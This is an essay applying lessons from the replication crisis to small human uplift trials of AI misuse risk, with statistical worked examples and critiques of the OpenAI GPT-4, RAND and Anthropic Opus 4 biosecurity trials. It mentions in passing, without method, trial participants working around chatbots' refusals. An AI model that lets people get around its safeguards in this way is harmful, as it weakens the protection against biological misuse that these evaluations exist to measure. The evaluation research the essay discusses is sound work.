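# Replication crisis lessons for small human studies of AI risk

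## The replication crisis and the human studies used to judge AI risk

In the 2010s, psychologists found that many published results in their field did not reappear when independent teams repeated the experiments with new participants. This is usually called the replication crisis. Common explanations are ordinary research habits: running small experiments, choosing an analysis after seeing the data, and publishing mainly positive results.

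Experiments on human participants have since become part of the evidence on how dangerous AI systems are. Some test whether a chatbot helps novices with hazardous tasks, and others test whether it changes people's opinions or leaves them less able to work and think unaided. Many of these experiments are small, and companies and governments draw on them when deciding which models to release and with what safeguards. Whether psychology's lessons apply to them depends on what went wrong in psychology, which takes a few statistical terms to explain.

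### A trial with two groups

Suppose researchers want to know whether access to an AI system helps people solve a technical problem. They run a randomised trial with 100 volunteers, randomly assigning 50 to work with the AI system and 50 to a control arm, which works without it but usually has ordinary internet access. Because the assignment is random, the two groups differ at the outset only by chance. If the difference in their results is too large for chance to explain, the AI system probably caused it.

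Suppose 30 of the 50 people with the AI system solve the problem (60 per cent) and 20 of the 50 without it do (40 per cent). The estimated effect is 20 percentage points. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the AI system made no difference, and here it is about 0.046. This is often misread as a 4.6 per cent chance that there is no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one just qualifies. The 95 per cent confidence interval is a range of plausible effects, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 of every 100 such trials. Here it runs from about 1 point to about 39, so the data are consistent with anything from a trivial benefit to a near-doubling of the success rate.

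A trial can report an effect that does not exist (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). With the usual threshold, about one trial in twenty of a useless tool will give a false positive. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the AI system raised success from 40 to 60 per cent, a trial with 100 people would reach significance only about half the time. Reaching 80 per cent power, a common target, would take nearly 200 people. If a trial had only 20 people and found the same percentages, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly minus 23 points to plus 63, which leaves open whether the AI system hinders people or helps them a great deal.

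### What happened in psychology

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. The 270 researchers obtained the original materials where they could, asked the original researchers to review each plan, and registered the plans publicly before they began. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 replications should have reached significance. Only 35 did, and that rate of 36 per cent became the best-known number of the crisis.

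The average effect also shrank, from a correlation coefficient of 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The success rate varied with the measure used. The replicating teams judged that 39 per cent of the effects had replicated, while combining the original and new data left 68 per cent of them statistically significant, though that calculation assumes that nothing had biased the original results.

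A failed replication does not prove that the first result was a false positive. The second result may be wrong, or an unnoticed difference between the two studies may matter. The replications had an average power of 92 per cent, meaning an average 92 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one published. If the real effect was only half that size, the chance was much lower. So the 62 failures probably include both effects that never existed and effects that the original papers exaggerated. Original results with p-values close to the significance threshold replicated less often than those with very low ones, while the experience of either research team made almost no difference. In cognitive psychology, 21 of 42 studies replicated, compared with 14 of 55 in social psychology.

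A project covering one year of three journals could, by chance, have drawn an unrepresentative sample. SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded, was a much larger test. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. They checked published work for three things: reproducibility (the same analysis of the same data), robustness (a different reasonable analysis of the same data) and replicability (the same question tested on new data).

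*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. By the most common criterion, a significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49.3 per cent of the papers and 55.1 per cent of the claims replicated. In about one paper in ten, the new data gave a significant result that ran against the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Psychology's replication rate, 49.0 per cent of 58 papers, was no lower than that of economics (42.5 per cent) or business research (47.2 per cent).

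Tyner and colleagues chose only positive claims for replication, and results selected for being positive will shrink somewhat when measured again, even without any misconduct. Feasibility also determined which of the 1,500 eligible papers teams were willing to repeat. The "about half" figure depends on how success is defined, since the replication rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent across 13 definitions. The drop in effect size holds despite these caveats, and in both projects it was half or more.

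### Three causes and three remedies

Tyner and colleagues list the explanations researchers most often give for such results, and three bear directly on studies of AI. Small samples lower power and make estimates erratic. Analytic flexibility, the freedom to choose among reasonable outcomes, tests, exclusions and thresholds, can change the conclusion. Publication bias is a gap between the results researchers publish and all the results they obtain. There are clear signs of it in this literature. Of the 100 studies from 2008, 97 reported positive results, and the SCORE teams, who recorded 3,066 claims from 200 papers, whatever their outcome, estimated that about 90 per cent were significant. Studies with ordinary power could not succeed that often unless many non-significant results had gone unpublished or been left out of the manuscripts.

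Reformers in psychology responded by changing research procedures. In preregistration, researchers make a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, outcome measures and analyses before they see the data. For a registered report, a journal reviews the article and accepts it in principle before the researchers collect the data. In a multi-site study, several teams run the same protocol in different places and pool their results. Both big replication projects preregistered their plans, and SCORE also had each design peer reviewed before the work started.

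None of this guards against a badly chosen measure. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication can use the same faulty instrument, in which case their results will agree and both be wrong. An AI risk experiment that measures the wrong thing would have the same problem however many people took part.

It is hard to say how far research on people and AI has absorbed these lessons. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) describes reading hundreds of experimental papers for work on financial decisions and finding "a field operating as if the replication crisis never happened". Collins reports that fewer than a tenth of the papers had open data, preregistration was rare, and many experiments had too little statistical power. This is one practitioner's impression rather than a systematic count, and the papers mostly concern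 how people use automated advice. Experiments on misuse are a separate and much smaller literature.

### What a human uplift study is

The experiments closest to safety decisions are called human uplift studies. They compare how well people do a task with and without access to an AI system. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, use the term for randomised trials and similar designs in any field, from biosecurity to customer service. They call the name a misnomer because some of these studies find that AI access does not help. Others use "uplift" differently, so two documents that report it can be measuring different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Safety Institute reserved the word for help to people with harmful aims, while OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one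 model version to the next.

The case for such studies is that they measure people. A benchmark, the standard way to test a model, counts the model's right answers to a fixed set of questions, and a model may score very well without enabling a novice to do anything new. The control arm is meant to isolate what the AI system adds to what a person could already find online. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that control participants can often use a commercial chatbot at home for the task, a weakness that drug trials rarely share. If they do, the measured difference between the arms shrinks, and a real effect becomes harder to detect.

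Large AI developers have published safety frameworks that tie the release of a model to risk thresholds, and uplift studies are one way to test whether a model has crossed a threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among these developers, and reports that the findings of Amazon's own trial informed decisions about safeguards and deployment. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial as part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. Legislation also adds to the demand for evaluations. According to Paskov and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act makes evaluations of the most advanced models mandatory, and New York's RAISE Act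 and California's SB 53 require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. These laws apply to evaluations in general, of which human trials are only one kind.

A false positive may therefore lead a company to restrict a useful model for no reason, and a false negative may lead it to release a dangerous one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues for caution about any single trial of this kind because effects in SCORE's replications were typically less than half their original size. That warning seems right for striking positive findings, but it is a poor guide to trials that report no clear effect, because SCORE excluded null results from its sample.

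### How large the studies are, and why many are small

The best available description of the field's sample sizes comes from interviews that Paskov and colleagues held in July and August 2025 with 16 experts, each of whom had run or was running at least one uplift study. The interviews covered 16 separate studies, some of them unpublished. Fifteen of the studies were randomised trials with at least two arms. Six dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and seven aimed, at least in part, to assess whether AI could enable the worst kinds of misuse. The number of participants ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000.

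The team used a snowball sample, starting with researchers who had published studies and asking the people it reached to suggest others. It approached 53 experts, and about a third agreed to talk. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked at US institutions, and only one came from an AI company, though AI companies run many of the trials that matter most for releases. In the later rounds, interviewees kept naming people already on the list, which suggests that the field is small and that the team had reached much of it. Even so, the median of 110 covers only these 16 studies and cannot be used as an estimate for all uplift studies.

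With that reservation, the typical sample size of the uplift studies falls between those of two literatures that replicated poorly. The original psychology studies that the Open Science Collaboration repeated typically had about 54 observations, and those in SCORE had about 206. A trial of 110 people, split evenly and scored as success or failure, is close to the worked example above and would detect a rise from 40 to 60 per cent a little more than half the time. Finer scores, or several measurements of each person, can raise that chance.

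Samples are small partly because the right participants are scarce. Researchers who study misuse cannot recruit actual attackers, so they look for stand-ins such as students or professionals. Paskov and colleagues report that some teams accept a smaller, more carefully selected group to reduce variation or dropout. Specialists are also expensive, and one interviewee who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much.

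More realistic tasks also cost more to study. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They call measuring uplift this way "expensive and time-consuming" and estimate that a study takes weeks to months, too long to repeat for every new model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, suggests in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that better automated tests could identify worrying models before a company pays for more demanding assessments. That would save money, but it would also mean that fewer models are tested in human trials.

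Security is probably a third reason samples are small, though the evidence is indirect. Each additional participant in a misuse study is another person practising a sensitive task with a capable system, so a cautious team has reason to limit the number of participants and vet them. Paskov and colleagues document security concerns that affect what researchers disclose, but it is an inference that such concerns also limit sample sizes.

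The same constraints make these studies hard to replicate, and replication is how psychology's problem was exposed. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that an uplift study is not "a static benchmark that you can just re-run", because each repeat needs a fresh group of participants. The AI system may also change. Another interviewee's team, while still designing its experiment, found that the model had begun to refuse more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. Participants change too, as more of them get used to working with chatbots. If a second team repeats a trial a year later and gets a different result, the two trials alone are not enough to tell whether the first result was a false positive or the model and participants had changed.

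## How small samples produce false and exaggerated results

A significant result from a small trial is usually weaker evidence than one with the same p-value from a large trial. The p-value takes the number of participants into account, but it describes only what happens when there is no effect. The strength of the evidence also depends on how often a trial of that size would detect a real effect, which small trials rarely do.

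### How many significant findings are true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out what this means for a whole field. Imagine that researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 200 are right. The prior odds that a tested effect is real (R) are then 200 to 800, or 0.25. With a significance threshold (α) of 0.05, the 800 wrong ideas produce about 40 false positives. If every study has 90 per cent power, the 200 right ideas produce 180 significant results, so about 82 per cent of the significant findings (180 of 220) are true. With 20 per cent power, the right ideas produce only 40 significant results, and half of the significant findings are false. The number of false positives is the same in both cases, but at low power there are far fewer true findings alongside them. The general formula is:

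share of significant findings that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) gives a simpler version, in which a significant result multiplies the prior odds that an effect is real by power divided by α. With α at 0.05, the odds are multiplied by 18 for a study with 90 per cent power and by 4 for a study with 20 per cent power.

The share of significant findings that are true depends heavily on R, which nobody can observe directly. If an effect is as likely to be real as not, R is 1, and 80 per cent of significant findings are true even at 20 per cent power. A capable chatbot probably helps novices at least a little with many tasks, so R may be higher than 0.25 for the main comparison in a human uplift study. It should be lower for a difference that turns up in one of a dozen subgroups.

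The formula also assumes complete and unbiased reporting. Ioannidis added a term for bias, the share of analyses that should have been non-significant but that researchers present as findings anyway. If that share is 10 per cent, the 82 per cent in the example falls to 61 and the 50 per cent falls to 33. The probability that a finding is real also falls when several teams test the same idea and people notice only the positive result. Suppose there are five teams, each with 90 per cent power, and R is still 0.25. If at least one team reports a significant effect, the probability that the effect is real is only a little over half.

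Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed with Ioannidis that more published claims are false than many people suspect, but objected that his model makes every study look like weak evidence. With α set at 0.05, the formula treats p-values of 0.049 and 0.0001 alike. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations work with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* takes up a different objection, that the model sorts effects into real and unreal. An AI system might raise a success rate by 2, 10 or 40 percentage points, and a safety decision depends on the size of the increase.

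### Why significant estimates are too large

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) examines how far a significant estimate is likely to be from the true effect. Every estimate has a standard error, which measures how much it would vary if researchers repeated the study with new participants. An estimate is usually called significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is smaller than 1.96 standard errors, every significant estimate exaggerates its size. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. A significant estimate can also have the wrong sign, so an AI system that helps people can appear to hinder them.

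The table gives both quantities for normally distributed estimates, next to the share of significant findings that are true when R is 0.25.

| Power | Significant findings that are true | Exaggeration ratio | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 1.06 | almost none |
| 80% | 80% | 1.12 | almost none |
| 50% | 71% | 1.4 | almost none |
| 20% | 50% | 2.3 | 0.5% |
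| 10% | 33% | 3.7 | 4.5% |

Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50 per cent power, and sign errors below about 10 per cent. In the trial of 100 people described earlier, the gap between the arms has to be at least about 20 points to reach significance. If the AI system really adds 10 points, the trial has about 17 per cent power, and its significant estimates are on average about two and a half times the true effect.

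Gelman and Carlin give the example of a psychology paper that reported a 17-point difference in voting preference between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. They assumed a true difference of 2 points, which they considered generous because polling suggests that few people change their vote during a campaign. On that assumption, the study had 6 per cent power, and a significant result had a 24 per cent chance of pointing the wrong way and would exaggerate the size of the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average. Another of their examples had the same problem despite having 2,972 participants, because the sample size a study needs depends on the size of the effect, and differences in the sex ratio of births are rarely larger than a percentage point or two.

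### How low power usually is

Medicine offers the largest body of evidence on the power of randomised trials. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), van Zwet, Schwab and Senn analysed 23,747 trials from the Cochrane database, a collection of systematic reviews in health care. Nobody knows the true effect in any one trial, but results across thousands of trials vary more than chance alone would produce, and researchers can use the excess to estimate how large real effects tend to be. Median power was 13 per cent. A trial with that much power would, if it reached significance, overstate the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. For trials that only just reached significance, whatever their power, the typical factor was 1.7.

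The trials' planners may have calculated correctly despite these figures, because planners choose a sample large enough to detect the benefit they hope for, and many treatments deliver less. Similarly, a human uplift study might have 90 per cent power to detect the smallest effect of concern (the smallest increase in capability that would change a safety decision) but low power to detect a much smaller real effect. Missing that smaller effect would do little harm, but any statistically significant estimate of it would be too large.

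Button and colleagues did much to draw attention to the problem in neuroscience in 2013. They took 49 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, treated each pooled effect as the truth, and calculated the power of the individual studies to detect it. The median was 21 per cent. *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the 730 studies and found that power varied widely, with a median of 11 per cent in studies of candidate genes and 50 per cent in the psychology studies. At least one part of the field has been slow to change. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker) reviewed 515 studies that tried to link psychological differences between people to measures of the brain, and found that the typical study was still severely underpowered and still reported positive findings.

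### Five people in each arm

Calculating an exaggeration ratio requires a guess at the true effect, and methodologists disagree about how useful such guesses are. Gelman and Carlin insist on taking the guess from outside the study, because a study that exaggerates an effect will also exaggerate its own power. Lakens sees little value in the calculation for individual studies, both in his post *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025) and, with colleagues, in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*. A sceptic can nearly always find a reason to assume a tiny effect, and can then dismiss any finding. Dividing a single estimate by the ratio does not correct it either, because the ratio is an average over many hypothetical studies. In a reply that Lakens published below the post, Gelman conceded that the method rests on strong assumptions but maintained that researchers should do this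 kind of analysis before almost any study.

Lakens's objection has some merit for human uplift studies, because there are few earlier trials on which to base a guess about the true effect. One alternative that doesn't require such a guess is the critical effect size, the smallest observed difference that can reach significance in a given design. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* suggests calculating it when planning a study and considering whether an effect that large is plausible.

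The pilot at Los Alamos had five people in each arm. In a trial of this size, a result in which three of the five people with the AI system succeed (60 per cent) and one of the five without it does (20 per cent) would be far from statistically significant. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, takes as given that four of the ten people succeeded. There are 210 ways to pick four people out of ten, and 55 of them put at least three of the four in the AI arm. The one-sided p-value, which counts only results that favour the AI system, is therefore 55/210, or about 0.26.

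A gap of three people is not enough either, because it gives a p-value of 0.08 or 0.10, depending on the totals. Only three results give a p-value below 0.05: four successes against none, five against one, and five against none. The critical effect size is therefore 80 percentage points.

If the AI system really raises the success rate from 20 to 60 per cent, a very large effect, this trial will detect it only about 14 per cent of the time. Every significant result will show a gap of 80 or 100 points, at least double the true 40. False positives are rarer than the significance threshold suggests, because so few of the possible results count as significant. A useless AI system would produce one at most about 1 per cent of the time. With samples this small, missing or exaggerating a real effect is a bigger worry than finding one that does not exist.

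An exaggerated result can lead researchers to make the next study too small. Van Zwet and Cator warn in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) that significant results from pilot studies in particular are likely to be gross overestimates. Suppose a team's pilot finds 90 per cent success in one arm and 10 per cent in the other. If the team takes that 80-point gap at face value, it will calculate that a second trial with five people per arm has about 74 per cent power. If the true gap is 40 points, as above, the power is 14 per cent and the trial will probably not find a significant difference. This may then look like a failed replication of a sound result.

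### What a non-significant result leaves open

A trial of this size will usually miss even a 40-point effect, so its most likely result is non-significant. Such a result is not evidence that the AI system made no difference, though readers often take it that way. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a conventional p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favour.

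The confidence interval is more informative. For three successes against one, a 95 per cent interval calculated by Newcombe's method, which suits small samples, runs from about a 16-point decrease in the success rate to a 73-point increase. The data are hard to reconcile with an effect outside that range, but they rule out little within it. If one person in each arm succeeded, the estimated effect would be zero, but the interval would still extend about 45 points in each direction. Such a trial could be reported as having "found no uplift" even if the AI system raised the success rate from 20 to 60 per cent.

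A non-significant difference can be mild evidence for an effect. *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* gives the example of a study repeated several times with the same result. If four trials each found three successes out of five with an AI system and one out of five without it, the combined totals would be 12 out of 20 and 4 out of 20, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.01. No single trial would be significant, but together they would be fairly strong evidence that the AI system helped.

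To support a claim of safety, researchers have to show that any effect is smaller than some limit. In an equivalence test, they set that limit in advance and check whether the data rule out larger effects. The whole confidence interval has to lie between a lower and an upper limit, but for safety only the upper limit matters. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposed framework for measuring harmful uplift, recommends these tests instead of reporting "no significant difference".

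Ruling out a rise in the success rate takes many more people than most human uplift studies have. Suppose the success rate is 40 per cent in the control arm and the AI system makes no difference. A trial then needs about 300 people per arm to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a rise of 10 points, using a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. Ruling out a rise of 20 points takes about 75 per arm, or 150 in total, while the median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110.

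Confidence intervals are also less reliable when people pay attention only to significant results. Van Zwet and colleagues found that among clearly significant results, 95 per cent intervals contain the true effect far less than 95 per cent of the time, because the estimates at their centre tend to be too large.

### Gaining precision without more people

Researchers can shrink the standard error without recruiting more participants. In a blog post, *Here are some ways of making your study replicable*, Gelman ranks better measurement above a larger sample and advises researchers to learn more from each participant.

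A small study can detect smaller effects by comparing people with themselves, which removes the lasting differences between individuals. *Bloom* (2025), a study of AI support for changing people's behaviour, had 54 participants. It would have needed about 90 to detect a change of 0.3 standard deviations within the same people, and about 352 to detect a difference of that size between two groups. However, a simple before-and-after comparison has no control arm, so people may have improved for other reasons. A trial can address this by having everyone work both with and without the AI system, in random order. But people who use the system first may remember what they learned from it, which makes their unaided work look better and the system's effect look smaller.

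Researchers can avoid that problem by keeping the arms separate and giving each person several tasks. The more similar a person's scores are across tasks, the less precision the extra tasks add. If the scores correlate at 0.5, giving each person four tasks instead of one improves precision as much as recruiting 60 per cent more people. At that correlation, no number of tasks can improve precision more than doubling the number of people would. Analysing five people with four tasks each as 20 separate participants would make the confidence interval too narrow.

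Graded scores usually carry more information than a pass or fail. If ability follows a bell curve and half the participants pass, a trial that records only passes needs about 57 per cent more people to match one that uses the full scores. If only one in ten passes, as may happen with a hard task, the pass-or-fail trial needs nearly three times as many. But a higher average score doesn't necessarily mean that participants have gained the ability that worries the researchers. An AI system might raise the average by helping novices through the early steps of a task without making them any more likely to finish it.

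Baseline measurements help by accounting for differences that existed before the trial, such as prior skill. If a pre-test correlates with the final score at 0.7, adjusting for it roughly halves the number of people needed. At 0.3, it reduces the number by only 9 per cent. With five people per arm, the data can support adjusting for at most one such measure. Researchers also have to choose the adjustment before seeing the results, or it becomes another source of analytic flexibility. Gelman wrote in reply to a reader that better experiments still leave room for people to pick out significant comparisons from noise.

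Gelman also suggests making the effect larger, by strengthening the treatment or by studying the people it is most likely to help. In a human uplift study, that could mean training participants to use the AI system well, or recruiting people with enough background to follow its advice but not enough to manage without it. A reader who tests programmes before wider use objected that results from favourable conditions may not hold elsewhere. This objection matters more when estimating the risk from ordinary users than when finding out how much an AI system could help a capable attacker.

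## Trials of written plans and answers

In many human uplift studies of misuse, participants write an answer or a plan and experts grade it, because carrying out the work would be unsafe. Grading text allows a lot of analytic flexibility. Researchers can score accuracy, completeness or originality, take the average score or count the people above a pass mark, and analyse the tasks one by one or together.

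### How much the choice of analysis matters

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used computer simulations to measure the effect of flexibility in analysis. They drew scores for groups of 20 simulated people from the same distribution, so every significant difference was a false positive. They then simulated a researcher who tried several analyses and reported whichever one gave a significant result.

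| What the researcher is free to do | False positives at the 0.05 threshold |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond one planned test | 5% |
| Test two related outcomes or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or look for different effects in men and women | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and choose which to compare | 12.6% |
| All four of the above | 60.7% |

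"False-Positive Psychology" reports a real experiment in which students who had listened to a Beatles song appeared to be nearly a year and a half younger than students who had listened to something else, after a statistical adjustment chosen to produce that result.

The simulations show how high the false positive rate can go, not how high it was in psychology. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many later articles cited the paper as a sign that false positives were common in the published literature. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote a 2012 article with a stranger misreading. It cited them to defend its small sample, arguing that a larger one might have produced a false positive. But a single planned test has the same false positive rate at any sample size.

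Analysts can also disagree when none of them is trying to get a significant result. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Their estimates of the odds ratio (the odds of a red card for darker-skinned players divided by the odds for lighter-skinned ones) ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The teams had used different statistical models and adjusted for 21 different sets of variables. If only one team had published its analysis, readers could not have known how much the answer depended on those decisions.

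### OpenAI's GPT-4 trial

In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial that tested whether GPT-4 helps people find information relevant to creating biological threats. Fifty experts with doctorates and laboratory experience took part, along with 50 students. Within each group, half used only the internet and half used the internet and GPT-4. OpenAI says it kept the sample small partly for security reasons, to limit how many people would be exposed to sensitive information.

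Each participant did five tasks. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which arm it came from. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants how difficult each task was. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Average completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. There was no clear difference in innovation, time taken or reported difficulty.

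The gap between experts and students is hard to interpret because the two groups used different models. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The scoring rules also affected the results, because participants who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced steps in the same part of the task. Walsh (2024) points out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who found nothing.

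OpenAI applied a multiplicity correction, which sets a stricter significance threshold when researchers run many tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect, 50 tests at the 0.05 threshold would still produce two or three false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 50 tests give a threshold of 0.001. OpenAI does not say what number it divided by. None of the differences was significant after the correction, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the result was inconclusive.

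According to a footnote, total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone and without the correction. OpenAI presumably means the experts' total, because the students' gain of 0.25 points would be significant only if the standard deviation of their average scores were as low as about half a point on a ten-point scale.

### One test or fifty

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued soon afterwards that OpenAI had used the wrong test and that readers should be worried rather than reassured. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. He thought this trial had an obvious hypothesis, that access to the model makes people more accurate, and that a single test of total accuracy would have addressed it.

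Marcus has a good point that the correction makes a real effect harder to detect. Suppose GPT-4 raised accuracy on every task by 0.6 standard deviations, and each person's scores on different tasks correlated at 0.5. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided test of total accuracy would detect the effect about 85 per cent of the time. If OpenAI tested the five tasks separately at a threshold of 0.001, at least one would pass a little under 40 per cent of the time. Testing the total detects the effect more often because averaging over five tasks removes some of the noise and a single test needs no correction. Separate tests are suited to finding out which tasks the model helps with.

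But Marcus chose total accuracy after OpenAI had disclosed that it would be significant. Someone else could have chosen completeness, or pooled the experts and students. A cautious analyst might correct for ten totals (five measures in two groups), which would lower the significance threshold to 0.005. Readers can't tell whether total accuracy would meet that threshold because, as Marcus complained, OpenAI did not report its p-value. He also complained that OpenAI had not named its test, but an appendix describes one-sided t-tests, repeated with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks. A one-sided test is reasonable when only an increase matters, though it makes significance easier to reach than the usual two-sided test.

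Marcus's other arguments are weaker. OpenAI had also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, and among the experts the count was higher with GPT-4 on all five. Marcus compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, which happens one time in 32. But the five results aren't independent like coin flips, because the same 50 experts did every task. If more able experts were assigned by chance to the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to lead on every task even if the model were useless. With a useless model, the GPT-4 arm would lead on all five about one time in six if the correlation between tasks were 0.5, and about one time in 13 if it were only 0.2.

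He also wrote that experts were "four times more likely to succeed" on one task. Four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the pass mark, compared with one of the 25 without it. The one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is about 0.17, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly a half to more than 30. If one more expert without GPT-4 had passed, the ratio would have been two. Marcus also picked this comparison from ten, and the most striking result among ten small comparisons usually overestimates the true effect.

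OpenAI also had to choose a pass mark. It tried 7, 8, 9 and 10, and found that too few people scored 9 or 10 on most tasks for those marks to be useful. At 7 and 8, experts with GPT-4 passed more tasks in total, but the difference was not significant. So the experts' gain would count as significant when measured by average accuracy but not by the number of tasks passed, though both are reasonable summaries of the same graded answers.

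Psychologists worried about flexibility mainly because researchers gained from finding effects. A company testing its own product may prefer to find none, and can use the same flexibility to do so. The company could split one overall question into many small ones and apply a severe correction, making a probable effect statistically non-significant. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this on purpose. It disclosed the unfavourable result, released its data, and argued that missing a real danger may be worse than a false alarm. Even so, readers give less weight to a result in a footnote than to the headline finding. Walsh, for example, says the trial concluded that the chatbot gave users no advantage.

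Marcus proposed a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test, which would settle the argument about the correction. How large a gain should count as dangerous would remain an open question, and OpenAI acknowledged that it did not know the answer.

### Twelve teams at RAND

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial by RAND, a US research organisation. The trial's result hardly depends on the choice of analysis but is very imprecise. In the main comparison, 12 teams of three people each wrote a plan over seven weeks, working up to 80 hours per person. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others each had the internet and a different language model. Experts in biology and security graded the plans' feasibility from 1 to 9, and the researchers combined the biology and security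 scores by taking the square root of their product.

Plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64). Each three-person team produced one plan together, so the team is the right unit of analysis. The trial therefore compared eight plans with four, even though 36 people took part.

Other reasonable analyses of the published scores give much the same answer. A simple average of the biology and security scores also puts the difference at 0.22 points. Comparing teams only within the same scenario gives a p-value of about 0.6. RAND left three other teams, all with a model, out of the main test. Two had little experience of biology or language models and did badly. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around models' refusals, had the best score of all 15 teams. However, it finished late and skipped a round of expert discussion that had lowered the other plans'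 scores. Adding only that team would bring the difference almost to zero, and adding all three would widen it to 0.34 points in favour of the internet-only teams.

The analyses agree, but they all rest on a small number of plans. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.25 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. That is roughly the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant, so the trial would miss a real effect of that size about half the time. They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Judging by the spread of the published scores, such a difference would need about 16 times as many teams just to reach significance.

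RAND nevertheless concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023. The scores support the narrower claim that no team, with or without a model, produced a satisfactory plan, but they cannot show that the models gave no help. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so the trial partly measured its safeguards. The researchers thought that differences between teams mattered more than access to a model, and recommended more teams with more evenly matched skills.

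The RAND and OpenAI results are compatible, though they are often contrasted. The experts in OpenAI's study improved by about 10 per cent of the scoring scale, and the upper end of RAND's interval is also about 10 per cent of its scale.

### Large ratios from small groups

Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 had a more alarming result. In a table of earlier studies, Gupta and colleagues list a 2.53-fold uplift for Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold uplift for the smaller Sonnet 4, with 8 to 10 people per condition and no significance test. The table has errors elsewhere, including a study credited to the wrong author, so these details may also be wrong. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also mention earlier trials with 8 to 10 participants, and say that Anthropic's findings contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter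 safeguards.

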